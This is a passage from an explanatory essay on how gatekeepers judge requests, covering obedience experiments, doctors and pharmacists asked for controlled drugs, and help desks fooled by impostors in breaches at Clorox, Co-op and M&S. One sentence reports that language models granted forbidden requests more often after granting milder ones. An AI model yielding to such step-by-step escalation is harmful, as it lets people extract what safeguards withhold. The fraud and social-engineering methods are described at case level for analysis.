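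Burger ran another version in which participants first saw somebody else refuse to continue. Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that this did not significantly reduce obedience. Summers also carried on after Bradley objected. A single refusal seems to offer less protection than one would hope, but when Milgram had two other people walk out during the experiment, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end.

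Milgram also tried giving the orders by telephone, and the share of participants who obeyed to the end fell to about one in five. This is another reason to suspect that many of the hoax calls failed.

None of these experiments shows that the small steps caused the obedience. Milgram never asked a comparison group to start at 450 volts, so his results don't show how many people would have given that shock without giving smaller ones first. Burger's participants also all started at the lowest voltage.

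### Why small steps might work

Freedman and Fraser's suggestion became the self-perception explanation, which holds that people infer what they are like from what they have done. It fits the householders' behaviour well, because a different person made the later request, often for a different cause, so little besides a changed self-image could have carried over. Direct tests have given mixed results. Gorassini and Olson (1995) found that changes in how helpful people thought they were did not produce matching changes in compliance. Burger and Caldwell (2003) found better support. People who were paid a dollar for the first favour were less likely to help later than people whom the researchers had praised as helpful. This fits the explanation because people who are paid can attribute the favour to the money rather than to their own good nature.

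This explanation is hard to extend to Summers, because she would have had to decide within an hour or so that she was the kind of person who strip-searches her staff. Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter as they went on, which does not suggest that they had come to see themselves as people who give strangers electric shocks.

People may also comply because they want to be consistent, even if their self-image hasn't changed. Someone who has publicly supported safe driving may feel awkward about refusing a larger request for the same cause, which would explain why the matching small sign worked best in the second experiment. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) found that the technique worked mainly on people who scored high on a questionnaire about valuing consistency. But consistency can also favour refusal. A manager who values being fair to her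 staff has to act against that value at some point to obey the caller, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why her latest actions counted for more than her long-standing principles.

One answer is that she had no clear point at which to stop. Going from 135 to 150 volts is no bigger a step than going from 120 to 135, so a person who accepted the last step will struggle to say why the next one is different. If that is right, we would expect people to stop when something other than the voltage changes. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, pooled several versions of the experiment and found that participants who disobeyed were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be released. In the version Burger copied, half of the 14 people who disobeyed had done so by then. Bradley's refusal is similar,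 since guarding a suspect might pass for part of an investigation, but taking away her apron and describing her body could not.

Milgram also thought that stopping became more painful with each step. A participant who quits at 300 volts has to admit that the shocks he gave at 285 were wrong, while one who continues can go on believing that everything so far was justified. To stop, Summers would have had to accept that she had stripped an innocent employee on a stranger's word. Bradley and Simms had nothing like that to admit. Acree mentions that managers were distressed when they discovered the caller had used them, but neither that distress nor the outcome of a call establishes that fear of such a realization kept them obeying.

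Self-perception and consistency are the better-supported explanations for favours between strangers, where the effect is modest. In the hoax calls and Milgram's experiments, authority probably explains most of the compliance. Among the additional causes, the lack of a stopping point has the best evidence, because it predicts where people stopped. Reluctance to admit a mistake is plausible and fits the newcomers' refusals, but it has been tested least directly.

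### The same request at the end

Suppose a stranger asks two neighbours to put the same large road-safety sign on their lawns. One of them signed a petition about California's beauty two weeks ago, at somebody else's request. The sign would spoil both lawns equally, and the petition reveals nothing about the stranger, so the two requests are equivalent by the definition used here. In principle, they should be accepted equally often. Yet in Freedman and Fraser's version, 47% of people who had been asked to sign the petition accepted the sign, against 17% of people who had not. The gap of 31 points has a standard error of about 14, and the meta-analyses suggest that a typical gap is smaller.

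The soap survey is a less exact case. A caller who promised to ask a few questions and then did so has given slight evidence that he is genuine, so it isn't unreasonable for a woman to trust him a little more three days later.

In the hoax calls, the earlier steps were evidence against the caller. No real officer would conduct an investigation this way, and once Summers had searched Ogborn and found nothing, there was less reason to suspect Ogborn of theft. By the time the caller asked for a man from outside the restaurant to guard Ogborn, Summers had more reason to refuse than someone who heard that demand at the start of a call, so if the small steps made her more willing to comply, they did so despite the evidence.

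A gatekeeper needs to remember what has happened, because it may reveal what the requester wants. Judging each request as though it were the first can miss requests that look harmless one at a time but add up to something harmful. For example, a contributor to XZ, a free compression program, used years of small, useful changes to gain control of it. But the gatekeeper also needs to avoid treating an earlier yes as a reason for another. In experiments, language models were more likely to grant some forbidden requests after granting milder ones.

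One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a colleague who knew the whole history but had taken no part in it would grant the next request. Summers had colleagues nearby all evening, but she brought them into the office to guard Ogborn, not to judge whether the search should continue.

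## Doctors and pharmacists asked for controlled drugs

Controlled drugs, such as strong opioid painkillers, are medicines that the law restricts more tightly than others because people misuse them or become dependent on them. To get one, a patient usually has to persuade a doctor to prescribe it and a pharmacist to dispense it. Both decide on incomplete evidence, since no test shows how much pain someone is in. But they handle such requests all the time, whereas a restaurant manager may never have taken orders from a policeman by phone before.

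Every nurse in Hofling's study received the same call, but researchers studying doctors have randomly varied the wording of the request while keeping the patient's symptoms the same.

### The same back pain, with and without a drug's name

In *Effects of Patient Medication Requests on Physician Prescribing Behavior* (2014), McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues showed 192 American primary care doctors a video of a patient whose symptoms strongly suggested sciatica, nerve pain that runs from the back down the leg. Half the doctors saw a patient who brought up oxycodone, a strong opioid. The patient had taken a spouse's leftover tablet the night before and was amazed at how well it worked. The other half saw a patient who asked only for something to help with the pain.

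Six actors, a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups, played the patient. Each recorded both requests, once dressed as a truck driver and once as a sales representative, so sex, ethnicity and occupation were balanced between the two halves. The doctors watched the video in their own offices during a working day and then said what they would do. *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017) reports, from the same interviews, how many doctors suspected the patient of "drug-seeking", meaning wanting the drug for something other than a medical need.

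| Doctor's response | Asked for oxycodone | Asked for help with pain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would prescribe oxycodone | 19 of 96 (20%) | 1 of 96 (1%) | 19 points |
| Would prescribe any narcotic | 63 of 96 (66%) | 53 of 96 (55%) | 10 points |
| Listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis | 20 of 96 (21%) | 3 of 96 (3%) | 18 points |

The gap for oxycodone is much too large to be due to chance. The gap for narcotics in general has a standard error of 7 points, so the request may not have affected whether a patient got a narcotic. But McKinlay and colleagues found that naming oxycodone made patients more likely to get a strong narcotic and less likely to get a weak one. According to Newsday's *Doctors often comply when patients ask for advertised drugs*, the researchers noted that doctors are generally advised against strong narcotics for sciatica. Still, four out of five doctors did not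 give the drug the patient had named.

The same doctors also watched a patient with arthritis of the knee. When the patient asked for Celebrex, a branded painkiller that is not an opioid, 53% would have prescribed it, compared with 24% when the patient named no drug. According to the researchers, Celebrex cost much more than the alternatives and worked no better. Naming a drug had an effect even when doctors had no reason to fear addiction, and they agreed to the request more often than they did for the opioid.

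The two sciatica videos are only loosely matched. The patients had the same symptoms and the same need for treatment, but one asked for oxycodone and the other asked for relief. The patient who asked for oxycodone also told the doctor that it had worked, which is a modest medical reason to prescribe it, and that the pills had been prescribed to someone else, which Fischer and colleagues call a potential "red flag". A doctor could defend reacting to either fact. The experiment shows that wording affected the doctors' decisions, but not that they treated equivalent requests differently.

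### Suspicious doctors who prescribed anyway

Fischer and colleagues found no sign that doctors who suspected drug-seeking would prescribe less. Of the 23 doctors who listed it as a possible diagnosis, 14 (61%) would have prescribed a narcotic, compared with 102 of the other 169 (60%). For oxycodone specifically, the figures were 2 of 23 and 18 of 169.

The oxycodone comparison is fairer if it includes only the 96 doctors who heard the patient name the drug. Almost no other doctors prescribed it, and 20 of the 23 suspicious doctors were in this group. Within the group, at most 2 of the 20 suspicious doctors (10%) would have prescribed oxycodone, against at least 17 of the other 76 (about 22%). With so few suspicious doctors, the difference could easily be due to chance, but suspicion may have had some effect on prescribing of the strongest drug.

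Fischer's team recorded interviews in which 95 of the doctors who had heard the request for oxycodone explained their thinking, and 52 of them raised the possibility of drug-seeking. Only two of the 52 decided that it was the most likely explanation, and neither would have prescribed a narcotic. The other 50 were unsure or thought the patient was probably genuine, and 37 of those 50 would have prescribed a narcotic.

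When asked how they had decided, 34 of those 50 gave some version of what the researchers call "the story fits". They had looked at whether the patient's symptoms, manner and sometimes job made sense together. One doctor mentioned that the patient was a vice president and added, "Perhaps I'm gullible, but I believed his story."

Actors played all the patients, and an impostor could fake a bad back just as convincingly. But the script described a person with real sciatica, so the doctors who believed it read the case correctly. None of the actors played a patient who was lying about the pain, so the experiment can't show how often this kind of reasoning leads doctors to the wrong conclusion.

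The doctors who would have prescribed a narcotic also gave much the same reasoning as those who would not. Of the 37 who would have prescribed one, 68% said the patient seemed truthful, as did 69% of the 13 who would not. Believing the patient was evidently not enough to settle the decision.

Other doctors relied on knowing the patient, whom the researchers had described as an established one, or said that everybody deserves the benefit of the doubt. Thirteen wanted more information first, but twelve of them would have prescribed something in the meantime. They typically proposed a few days' supply, followed by a physical examination or a scan. This limits the harm whether the doctor has wrongly trusted or wrongly doubted the patient. Many gatekeepers don't have a partial option like this. Someone asked for a password, for example, can only give it or refuse.

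### Actors who asked for an antidepressant

A patient in a video cannot be disappointed, argue or come back next week, so Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) used simulated clients in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*. Simulated clients are trained people who pose as customers or patients so that researchers can record what staff actually do. Antidepressants need a prescription but are not controlled drugs, so the doctors had less to fear from a mistake.

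The actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 doctors in California and New York State in 2003 and 2004. Some described major depression, and others described adjustment disorder, a passing low mood brought on by events, for which the case for medication is weaker. Actors portraying the same condition described the same symptoms. About a third of the actors asked for a particular brand, a third asked about medication in general and a third asked for nothing. Doctors suspected they had seen an actor in 13% of the visits.

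| Request | Antidepressant prescribed, major depression | Antidepressant prescribed, adjustment disorder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% | 21 points |
| General | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Brand name | 53% | 55% | −2 points |

Each percentage rests on about 50 visits, which gives the differences in the last column standard errors of 8 to 10 points.

Asking made a prescription far more likely for both illnesses. The last column matters more, because a good gatekeeper should respond to the illness. Doctors distinguished between the two illnesses when patients asked for nothing, and did so at least as well when patients asked in general terms. But when patients named a brand, those with a passing low mood got an antidepressant as often as those with major depression.

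According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a drug-safety newsletter, two-thirds of the adjustment-disorder patients who asked for the brand Paxil and were prescribed an antidepressant got Paxil. No doctor prescribed it to a patient with the same symptoms who had made no request.

Doctors were also more likely to consider and record a mental health diagnosis when the actor asked for medication, according to a news release on the study from NIH, the American government's medical research agency. The rate rose from 65% to 88% for depression and from 18% to 50% for adjustment disorder. The request may have made doctors pay more attention to the patient's mood, or they may have needed a diagnosis to justify a prescription they had already decided on.

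Some evidence supports the first explanation when the request was general. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) describes research led from the University of California, San Francisco, in which patients who raised the subject in general terms got a more thorough evaluation than those who named a brand or asked for nothing. Their doctors were also more likely to ask about suicidal thoughts. A general request seems to start a conversation, while a doctor can answer a request for a brand with a yes or no.

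A patient who asks for an antidepressant shows the doctor that she is willing to take it, which the doctor can properly consider when treating depression. But willingness cannot explain why, among patients with the weaker medical case, asking for a brand name worked better than making a general request. That 16-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so the true gap may be smaller.

Doctors may also give way because refusing is unpleasant. In *Self-Reported Practices and Emotions in Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Noncancer Pain*, a survey of German physicians, 43% reported negative feelings when a patient with back pain asked for a higher opioid dose. About a quarter felt pressure, a quarter helplessness and a quarter anger, and some felt more than one of these. Those with negative feelings had 1.7 times the odds of prescribing ultrafast-acting fentanyl, which the survey counted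 as a breach of guidelines. The survey can't show that the feelings caused the prescribing, because doctors who prescribe freely may get more requests for higher doses and dislike them.

### Three visits to the same pharmacies

A request to a pharmacist normally comes with a document, which can serve as the pretext. For *Compliance of private pharmacies in Uganda with controlled prescription drugs regulations*, Kamba, Mulangwa and colleagues (2020) sent simulated clients to 27 pharmacies that stocked pethidine, a strong opioid injection used for surgical pain. The clients bought the drug if the staff offered it.

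On the first day, a client asked for pethidine without a prescription, and five of the 27 pharmacies sold it. The next day, a different client presented a plainly invalid prescription, missing the dose and some of the prescriber's details, and ten pharmacies sold the drug. On the third day, clients visited the nine wholesalers in the group with bulk orders from invented clinics and pharmacies. The orders had neither a stamp nor the regulator's authorisation, but four wholesalers supplied the drug.

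For the 27 pharmacies,

compliance gap = 10/27 − 5/27 = 0.185,

or about 19 percentage points in favour of the invalid prescription. Both clients wanted the same drug, and it would have done the same harm in the wrong hands. A badly completed form might be very slight evidence of a real patient with a careless doctor, but the law told staff to refuse both clients. This is closer to a matched pair of equivalent requests than anything in the studies of doctors.

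But the numbers are too small to establish the gap. The same pharmacies received both visits, so the right test is based on how many changed their answer. Kamba and colleagues did not run this test, and their totals don't show which pharmacies sold on both days. In the most favourable case, the five pharmacies that sold without a prescription all sold again the next day, and five others switched from refusing to selling. Even then, if the prescription made no difference, five switches would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16, which just misses the usual threshold of one in 20.

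The order of the visits may have affected the result, because the one without a prescription always came first. Staff who had turned away one stranger asking for pethidine might have been warier of another the next day, which would make the true effect of the form larger than 19 points. Or the first visit might have made the second seem less unusual, which would make the true effect smaller. Staff also saw a different person on each visit, so some of the gap may reflect who was more convincing. For the wholesalers, four out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

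The researchers went from one pharmacy to the next on the recommendation of people who knew where to find pethidine, so the pharmacies were not typical of Uganda. Staff had also agreed some weeks earlier that researchers might return as customers. If they remembered this, the true rates of illegal sale are probably higher than the study found.

Kamba's team also asked staff about their practice. Of the 28 pharmacies that said they stocked pethidine, 22 (79%) claimed to sell it only on prescription, and 22 of the 27 visited (81%) did refuse the client who had none. Claims and behaviour matched much better here than in Hofling's study, where one group of nurses predicted their refusals on paper and another group was telephoned. But the staff were asked about sales without a prescription, and only 63% refused the invalid one. People may report honestly on an obvious breach without noticing,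 or mentioning, that they accept poor paperwork. Kamba and colleagues also cite a study in Hanoi where 20% of pharmacies admitted giving out antibiotics for children's respiratory infections, but 83% did so for simulated clients.

Pharmacies whose staff the regulator had invited to a workshop, or whose narcotics it had audited, kept better stock records but were no more likely to report insisting on prescriptions. Only about a third had a pharmacist on the premises on the day of the survey, and two-thirds of the people handing out medicines were nurses or midwives. These results therefore reflect who was serving customers as much as how pharmacists judge a request.

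### Database alerts in Australia

A pharmacist with access to a patient's records can check them instead of relying on the form or the patient's manner. Australian states run prescription monitoring programmes, databases that show in real time which controlled medicines doctors have prescribed and pharmacists have supplied to a patient in the past 90 days. The system shows a red alert if the dose is high or the patient has used several prescribers, and a green one if it finds no risk.

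Picco, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, gave 598 pharmacists short written cases about patients with an opioid prescription and asked them to rate how likely they were to supply the drug, from 0 to 10. The researchers varied eight features of the cases at random, including the alert, and analysed 3,370 answers.

| Feature of the case | Compared with | Change in likelihood of supply |
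|---|---|---|
| Red alert, several prescribers | Green alert | −3.79 |
| Red alert, high dose | Green alert | −2.76 |
| Also prescribed diazepam, a sedative | No diazepam | −0.48 |
| Unemployed | Employed | −0.42 |
| Depression | No other long-term illness | −0.30 |
| Hepatitis C | No other long-term illness | −0.26 |
| Oxycodone, 40 mg twice a day | 10 mg twice a day | −0.26 |
| Regular customer | New customer | +0.25 |
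| Aged 75 | Aged 35 | +0.29 |

The alerts mattered far more than anything about the person. An alert is much better evidence than the cues the doctors in Fischer's study relied on, because an impostor can dress well and tell a coherent story but cannot easily change a record of what other pharmacies have supplied.

Quadrupling the dose on the prescription lowered pharmacists' willingness to dispense by about a quarter of a point, while an alert that the dose was high lowered it by nearly three points. Part of the reason is that the alert covers everything the patient received over 90 days, which one prescription cannot show. But pharmacists also seem to give much more weight to a warning than to the dose that triggered it. A similar alert might have helped the nurses who overlooked the limit on Hofling's label, though it would not help against a risk that the database doesn't track.

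Picco and colleagues, like McKinlay and colleagues, measured stated intentions rather than conduct. The pharmacists responded to an alert in a written case, with no queue and no patient at the counter. The survey's other question was a little closer to practice because it asked about the previous three months. Pharmacists in Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland said that an alert had led them to refuse in about 14% to 16% of cases on average, compared with 3.5% in Western Australia.

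Western Australia's programme was voluntary and only months old, so pharmacists there may have seen fewer alerts or been less sure how to respond. Voluntary checking cannot be the whole explanation, because New South Wales had it too. The typical pharmacist everywhere refused less often than the average suggests. In Victoria, the median was 8%, half the mean, because a minority of pharmacists refused very often. All these figures rely on pharmacists' memories, and 57% of those who received the survey did not answer it.

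### Fraud in a doctor's name

American law makes the pharmacist a second gatekeeper. *Purpose of issue of prescription* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 21, section 1306.04) requires a prescription for a controlled drug to have a legitimate medical purpose and to come from a practitioner acting in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for this, but the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility". Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) describes the arrangement as providing for "at least 2 gatekeepers".

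The penalties apply to a person who *knowingly* fills a false prescription, so being deceived does not by itself make a pharmacist an offender. Under guidance from Wisconsin DSPS, the state's licensing agency, a pharmacist must also use sound professional judgement about whether a prescription is legitimate. By that standard, whether a pharmacist decided well depends on their judgement at the time, not on whether the prescription later turns out to be genuine.

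The law also leaves an opening for impostors. A neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lets a doctor's employee or agent pass a prescription on to the pharmacy, so a pharmacist has no reason to be surprised to hear from a receptionist. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) indicted a 21-year-old man accused of exploiting this kind of trust. According to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Massachusetts man allegedly posed as a doctor, sold prescription drugs*, prosecutors alleged that he called pharmacies in three counties over about eight months, posing as a doctor or a member of the doctor's staff and using stolen professional details. He wanted promethazine with codeine, a cough medicine that he then sold on the street. The office later announced his guilty plea in *AG's Office Secures Guilty Plea From Stoughton Man For Prescription Fraud*.

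A caller who knows a doctor's name and registration number may have stolen them, so the pharmacist needs a call-back check to the practice.

Electronic prescribing is meant to make forgery harder. Stolen prescription pads, which Kamba and colleagues mention as one source of supply for American drug dealers, are no use where prescriptions arrive through a secure account, but someone still has to check who is opening the account. In January 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, in *Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison*, described a group that stole the personal details of dozens of doctors and opened prescribing accounts in their names. Between September 2020 and May 2023 the group sent at least 5,600 false prescriptions for controlled drugs, including oxycodone, to pharmacies across the country. The leader was sentenced to 65 months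 in prison.

The main deception no longer took place at the pharmacy counter. A forged paper form has to get past a pharmacist each time, but a false account, once open, produces prescriptions that look like any other doctor's. The group still worried about pharmacists, and one member asked a pharmacy technician how doctors normally prescribe so that the false prescriptions would not stand out.

The group had also bribed telephone company employees to transfer doctors' numbers to phones it controlled. While a transfer was in place, a pharmacist who called the doctor's number back to check would have reached the impostors.

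Two other recent cases involved real doctors rather than impostors. DEA's *North Carolina Physician Sentenced to Prison* (2026) describes a doctor who conspired to let others use his Drug Enforcement Administration registration number for thousands of unlawful prescriptions for buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors also use to treat addiction. The Justice Department's *Texas Physician Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison* describes a doctor who ran a cash-only clinic that sold prescriptions for more than 3 million opioid pills to street dealers. A pharmacist who called the Texas clinic would have heard that the prescriptions were real. Checking identity does not establish medical purpose, which is why pharmacists are legally expected to consider both.

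As with the hoax calls to restaurants, we can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because most of the calls and forms that pharmacists turned away leave no record.

### Refusing patients in real pain

Any check that stops impostors can also stop real patients. A patient with sciatica should tell the doctor which tablet helped, but in Fischer and colleagues' experiment, doing so raised the share of doctors who thought of drug-seeking from 3% to 21%. The researchers warn that this label can stigmatise people and leave their pain untreated. Treating a request for a named drug as a warning sign may also be a poor way to catch impostors, because someone who wants the drug for resale can learn to ask vaguely and let the doctor suggest it, while an honest patient has no reason to think that naming it is a mistake.

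Fischer and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians more often assumed that patients from ethnic minorities were drug-seeking. In their own experiment, however, doctors suspected 20% of the white patients, 8% of the Black patients and 8% of the Hispanic patients, although the evidence for this difference was borderline after adjusting for other factors. The doctors knew that the researchers were recording their answers, which may have made some of them careful about whom they accused.

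Good evidence can also lead to wrongful refusals if genuine patients greatly outnumber the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 people who bring in an opioid prescription intend to misuse or sell the drug. An alert appears for 60% of them and 6% of the rest, so it is ten times as common among those who intend misuse or sale. A pharmacist who refuses on every alert stops 30 of the 50 but also turns away 57 of the 950 genuine patients. A genuine patient can trigger an alert by having several prescribers, for example after moving house or while seeing both a surgeon and a family doctor.

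Picco and colleagues list harms that researchers have observed in the United States, where some monitoring databases are open to the police as well as to health workers. Patients have faced refusals and stigma, and some have had their opioids reduced too fast or stopped abruptly. Australia designed its programmes as a clinical aid, to start a conversation about risk. We can't tell from the refusals reported there whether it has avoided the same harms, because nobody checked how many of the refused patients needed the medicine.

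In the Australian table, being unemployed, depressed or infected with hepatitis C each lowered willingness to supply by less than half a point. But these effects can add up in one person, and people with long-term pain often have other illnesses or cannot work.

Kravitz and colleagues found that patients with depression were more likely to get help when they asked for it. They counted a doctor's first response as minimally acceptable if it included an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist or another appointment within two weeks. Patients got at least one of these in 98% of visits when they made a general request, 90% when they named a brand and 56% when they asked for nothing. If doctors had ignored requests altogether, they would have been harder to manipulate, but many depressed patients would have gone home with no help.

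Doctors often refused the drug even when patients asked for it. NEJM Clinician, in a summary of research on how doctors say no, reports 199 visits in which actors requested antidepressants. Doctors denied the prescription in 36% of the visits where the history suggested depression and 53% of those where it suggested adjustment disorder. Doctors therefore also refused patients with the stronger case for the drug, though not every refusal was a mistake, since a referral can be a sound alternative to a pill.

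A test of gatekeepers can easily miss wrongful refusals. Kamba's team sent no client with a valid prescription, so a pharmacy that refused every client would have had a perfect record on all three days. To measure wrongful refusals too, researchers would have to send clients with valid prescriptions to the same pharmacies and count how many the staff turned away.

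## Help desks that reset passwords for impostors

A company's help desk restores access for employees who have forgotten a password or lost the phone they use to log in. Many companies now use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a prompt that the employee approves on a phone. MFA stops an attacker who has only stolen a password, but it also locks out an employee who has lost the phone, so the help desk has to be able to register a new one. If it registers an impostor's phone, the prompts go to the impostor from then on.

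An attacker needs only one way into an account, so a company that strengthens its login but not its password recovery gives attackers a reason to call the help desk. The agent who answers can let an impostor in by skipping the identity check, or can do the check properly and still be fooled because the impostor knows the answers.

### Passwords given out on request

In July 2025, the bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT contractor that had run its help desk since 2013, over a hack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that one of the hackers repeatedly asked Cognizant's agents for employees' passwords, and that the agents provided them without checking who was asking. A Reuters report in Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, links the hack to Scattered Spider, a group that specialises in deceiving help desks.

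Clorox says it had given the agents a procedure. As Cognitive Business News summarises it, an agent had to send the caller to a self-service password tool, or confirm the caller's user ID and manager's name before resetting anything. E-mails then had to go to the employee and the manager to confirm the change. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025) adds that the contract required the desk to verify callers' identities through MyID, an internal Clorox system. The complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls in which, Clorox alleges, agents reset passwords without verifying the caller at all. In one, the caller said he had no password, and the agent replied, "So let me provide the password to you OK?"

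The lawsuit also claims that Cognizant had told Clorox its agents knew the rules. CISO2CISO, quoting the complaint, reports that Clorox asked for an updated procedure in February 2023. It says the head of Cognizant's help desk eventually confirmed that the procedure was in place, commenting "Educated the team", which Clorox calls a lie.

Cognizant denies responsibility, saying that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity and that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed. It also complains that Clorox had an "inept internal cyber security system" (Croft, 2025, *Cognizant calls Clorox's cyber team 'inept', accuses it of shifting blame*). Weak defences inside Clorox's network might explain why a few stolen passwords did so much damage, but they don't affect whether an agent should have handed the passwords over.

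No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims: breach of contract, breach of the covenant of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. In March 2026 a California judge threw out the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). No trial or settlement seems to have followed by early October 2026.

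Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. About $50 million went on repairs, and the rest was lost because it could not ship products to shops. It also blames Cognizant for mistakes during the clean-up, so even by its own account the phone calls may not have caused the whole loss.

Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who was not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts, but that if the hacker only had to ask, it was negligence and not social engineering. By the definition used here he still used a pretext, because he claimed to be an employee, though the claim hardly had to be convincing. If Clorox is right, the agents never judged whether it was. Nearly all of Hofling's nurses likewise failed to ask who Dr Smith was.

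Following the procedure might not have stopped him either. A prepared impostor can find out a user ID and a manager's name, which would have been enough to pass the check. The self-service tool and the e-mail to the manager look like the stronger parts of Clorox's rules.

### Correct answers from an impostor

At the Co-op, a British retailer, the caller did pass a check. Rob Elsey, the company's chief digital information officer, told MPs in July 2025 that the attackers impersonated a colleague, answered a number of security questions correctly and got the colleague's account reset. They began to misuse it about an hour later, on 25 April 2025 (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *UK economic security*, 2025).

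Co-op's monitoring systems detected the attack within minutes and restricted the account. The company stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. To do so, it had to cut off parts of its own network and rebuild about 40 key pieces of equipment. Restoring service took about two weeks. Co-op (2026) estimates that these protective measures reduced its 2025 revenue by £285 million and its profit by £107 million.

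Elsey did not tell the MPs what the questions were, but by his account the agent did what such a procedure requires. An employee and an impostor who both answer every question correctly look the same to the agent, who could help one and refuse the other only by guessing. So a gatekeeper who treats equivalent requests alike can still let an impostor in if the rules accept poor evidence.

Correct answers become weaker evidence as impostors prepare better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of real employees answer the questions correctly and only 5% of impostors do. The ratio L is then 95/5 = 19, and correct answers are good evidence that the caller is a real employee. If impostors do enough research for 80% of them to pass, L falls to about 1.2 and correct answers are almost no evidence. Each theft of personal data also makes later impostors' research easier. The Co-op attackers copied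 members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth, which organisations often use to check identity.

Attackers had entered the systems of another British retailer, Marks & Spencer (M&S), eight days earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they had posed as a particular person, using that person's details, and that the entry also involved a third party. He estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other savings. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show £131.3 million of costs related to the incident and £100 million of insurance proceeds.

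The casino company MGM Resorts told the American financial regulator that a cyberattack in September 2023 would cost it $100 million (Fox Business, *MGM Resorts racks up $100M cost from cyberattack*, 2023). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attackers reportedly picked out an employee on LinkedIn before calling the help desk.

Norman also pointed out that 50,000 people work on M&S's systems and that an attacker has to be lucky only once. If each call succeeds with probability p, and the calls are independent, then

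P(at least one of n calls succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 95% of agents would refuse a certain impostor. If he can call 20 times, his chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A refusal rate that would look excellent in a study of individual nurses or pharmacists can therefore leave a company badly exposed. This calculation assumes the calls are independent, but they don't have to be. If an agent who refuses a caller puts a warning on the account, the next agent has better evidence.

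### The call from the agent's side

Almost everyone who calls for a new password is an employee who needs one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one request in 5,000 comes from an impostor and that an agent handles 40 a day. The agent will meet an impostor about once every 125 working days, and could grant every request without a check and still be right 99.98% of the time. Agents find it hard to stay suspicious under those conditions, and when they act on a suspicion, they usually annoy a colleague.

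The agent may also never learn of a mistake. At the Co-op, an hour passed between the reset and the first sign of trouble, long enough for an agent to close the call and take others. Hofling's nurses, who had to carry the pills to a patient's bed, could see much more clearly whom they might harm.

Help desks also hire and train people to be helpful. Jurgen Kutscher, who runs consulting at the security firm Mandiant, says in The Register's *Voice phishing skyrockets as smooth crims talk their way in* (2026) that the calls work partly because a help desk "by default, tries to help". Managers often reinforce the habit by measuring how quickly agents finish a call and how many problems they solve on first contact, and a careful identity check makes both numbers worse.

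Outsourcing probably adds to the problem. A contractor's agent doesn't know the employees' voices and can't walk over to see who is asking. The contractor hears complaints about slow resets every day, but the client bears most of the loss from a mistaken one unless it can recover the money in court, as Clorox is trying to do. In a company with tens of thousands of staff, though, an in-house agent wouldn't recognise most callers either. The known cases come from lawsuits and testimony rather than experiments, so they don't show how much any of these pressures contributed.

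### How often impostors telephone

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers intrusions that the Google-owned firm investigated in 2025. Of the cases where investigators could tell how the attackers first got in, 11% began with voice phishing, in which a caller deceives somebody over the telephone. Only the exploitation of software flaws was more common, at 32%. E-mail phishing had fallen from 22% in 2022 to 6%. Kutscher (2026), summarising the findings, connects this fall with better automated defences. Software can scan a message for a dangerous link before anyone reads it, but it has much less to work with in a live conversation.

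Help desks account for only part of the 11%, because Mandiant's category also includes calls to other employees. In one campaign, callers persuaded staff to reveal passwords and authorise a tampered version of a business application. In another, a group that overlaps with Scattered Spider posed as employees and asked help desks for new passwords and changes to MFA settings. Mandiant changed its categories to separate live conversations from e-mail, which makes comparisons with earlier years less certain.

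Hurley (2026) reports in the trade publication IT Brew that voice-phishing incidents doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the 2026 threat-hunting report from CrowdStrike, another security firm. The doubling doesn't show how common these calls are.

The shares also depend heavily on each firm's clients and the categories it uses. According to Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026), phishing was the entry point in 37% of Cisco Talos's cases with a known entry point in the third quarter of 2026. As with the restaurant and pharmacy cases, most failed calls go uncounted, so none of these figures can show how often help desks give in.

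### Callers who pose as the help desk

Some impostors call employees, claim to work for the help desk or the security team, and ask them to log in. The employee then becomes the gatekeeper, with one password to protect and usually less practice than a help desk agent at questioning callers.

Attackers targeted the cybersecurity company ReliaQuest on 22 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (2026). They built a copy of the company's login page at a similar web address. They called several employees, claiming each time to be a named member of the security team, and tried to direct them to the page. One employee entered a password there and approved the MFA prompt on a phone.

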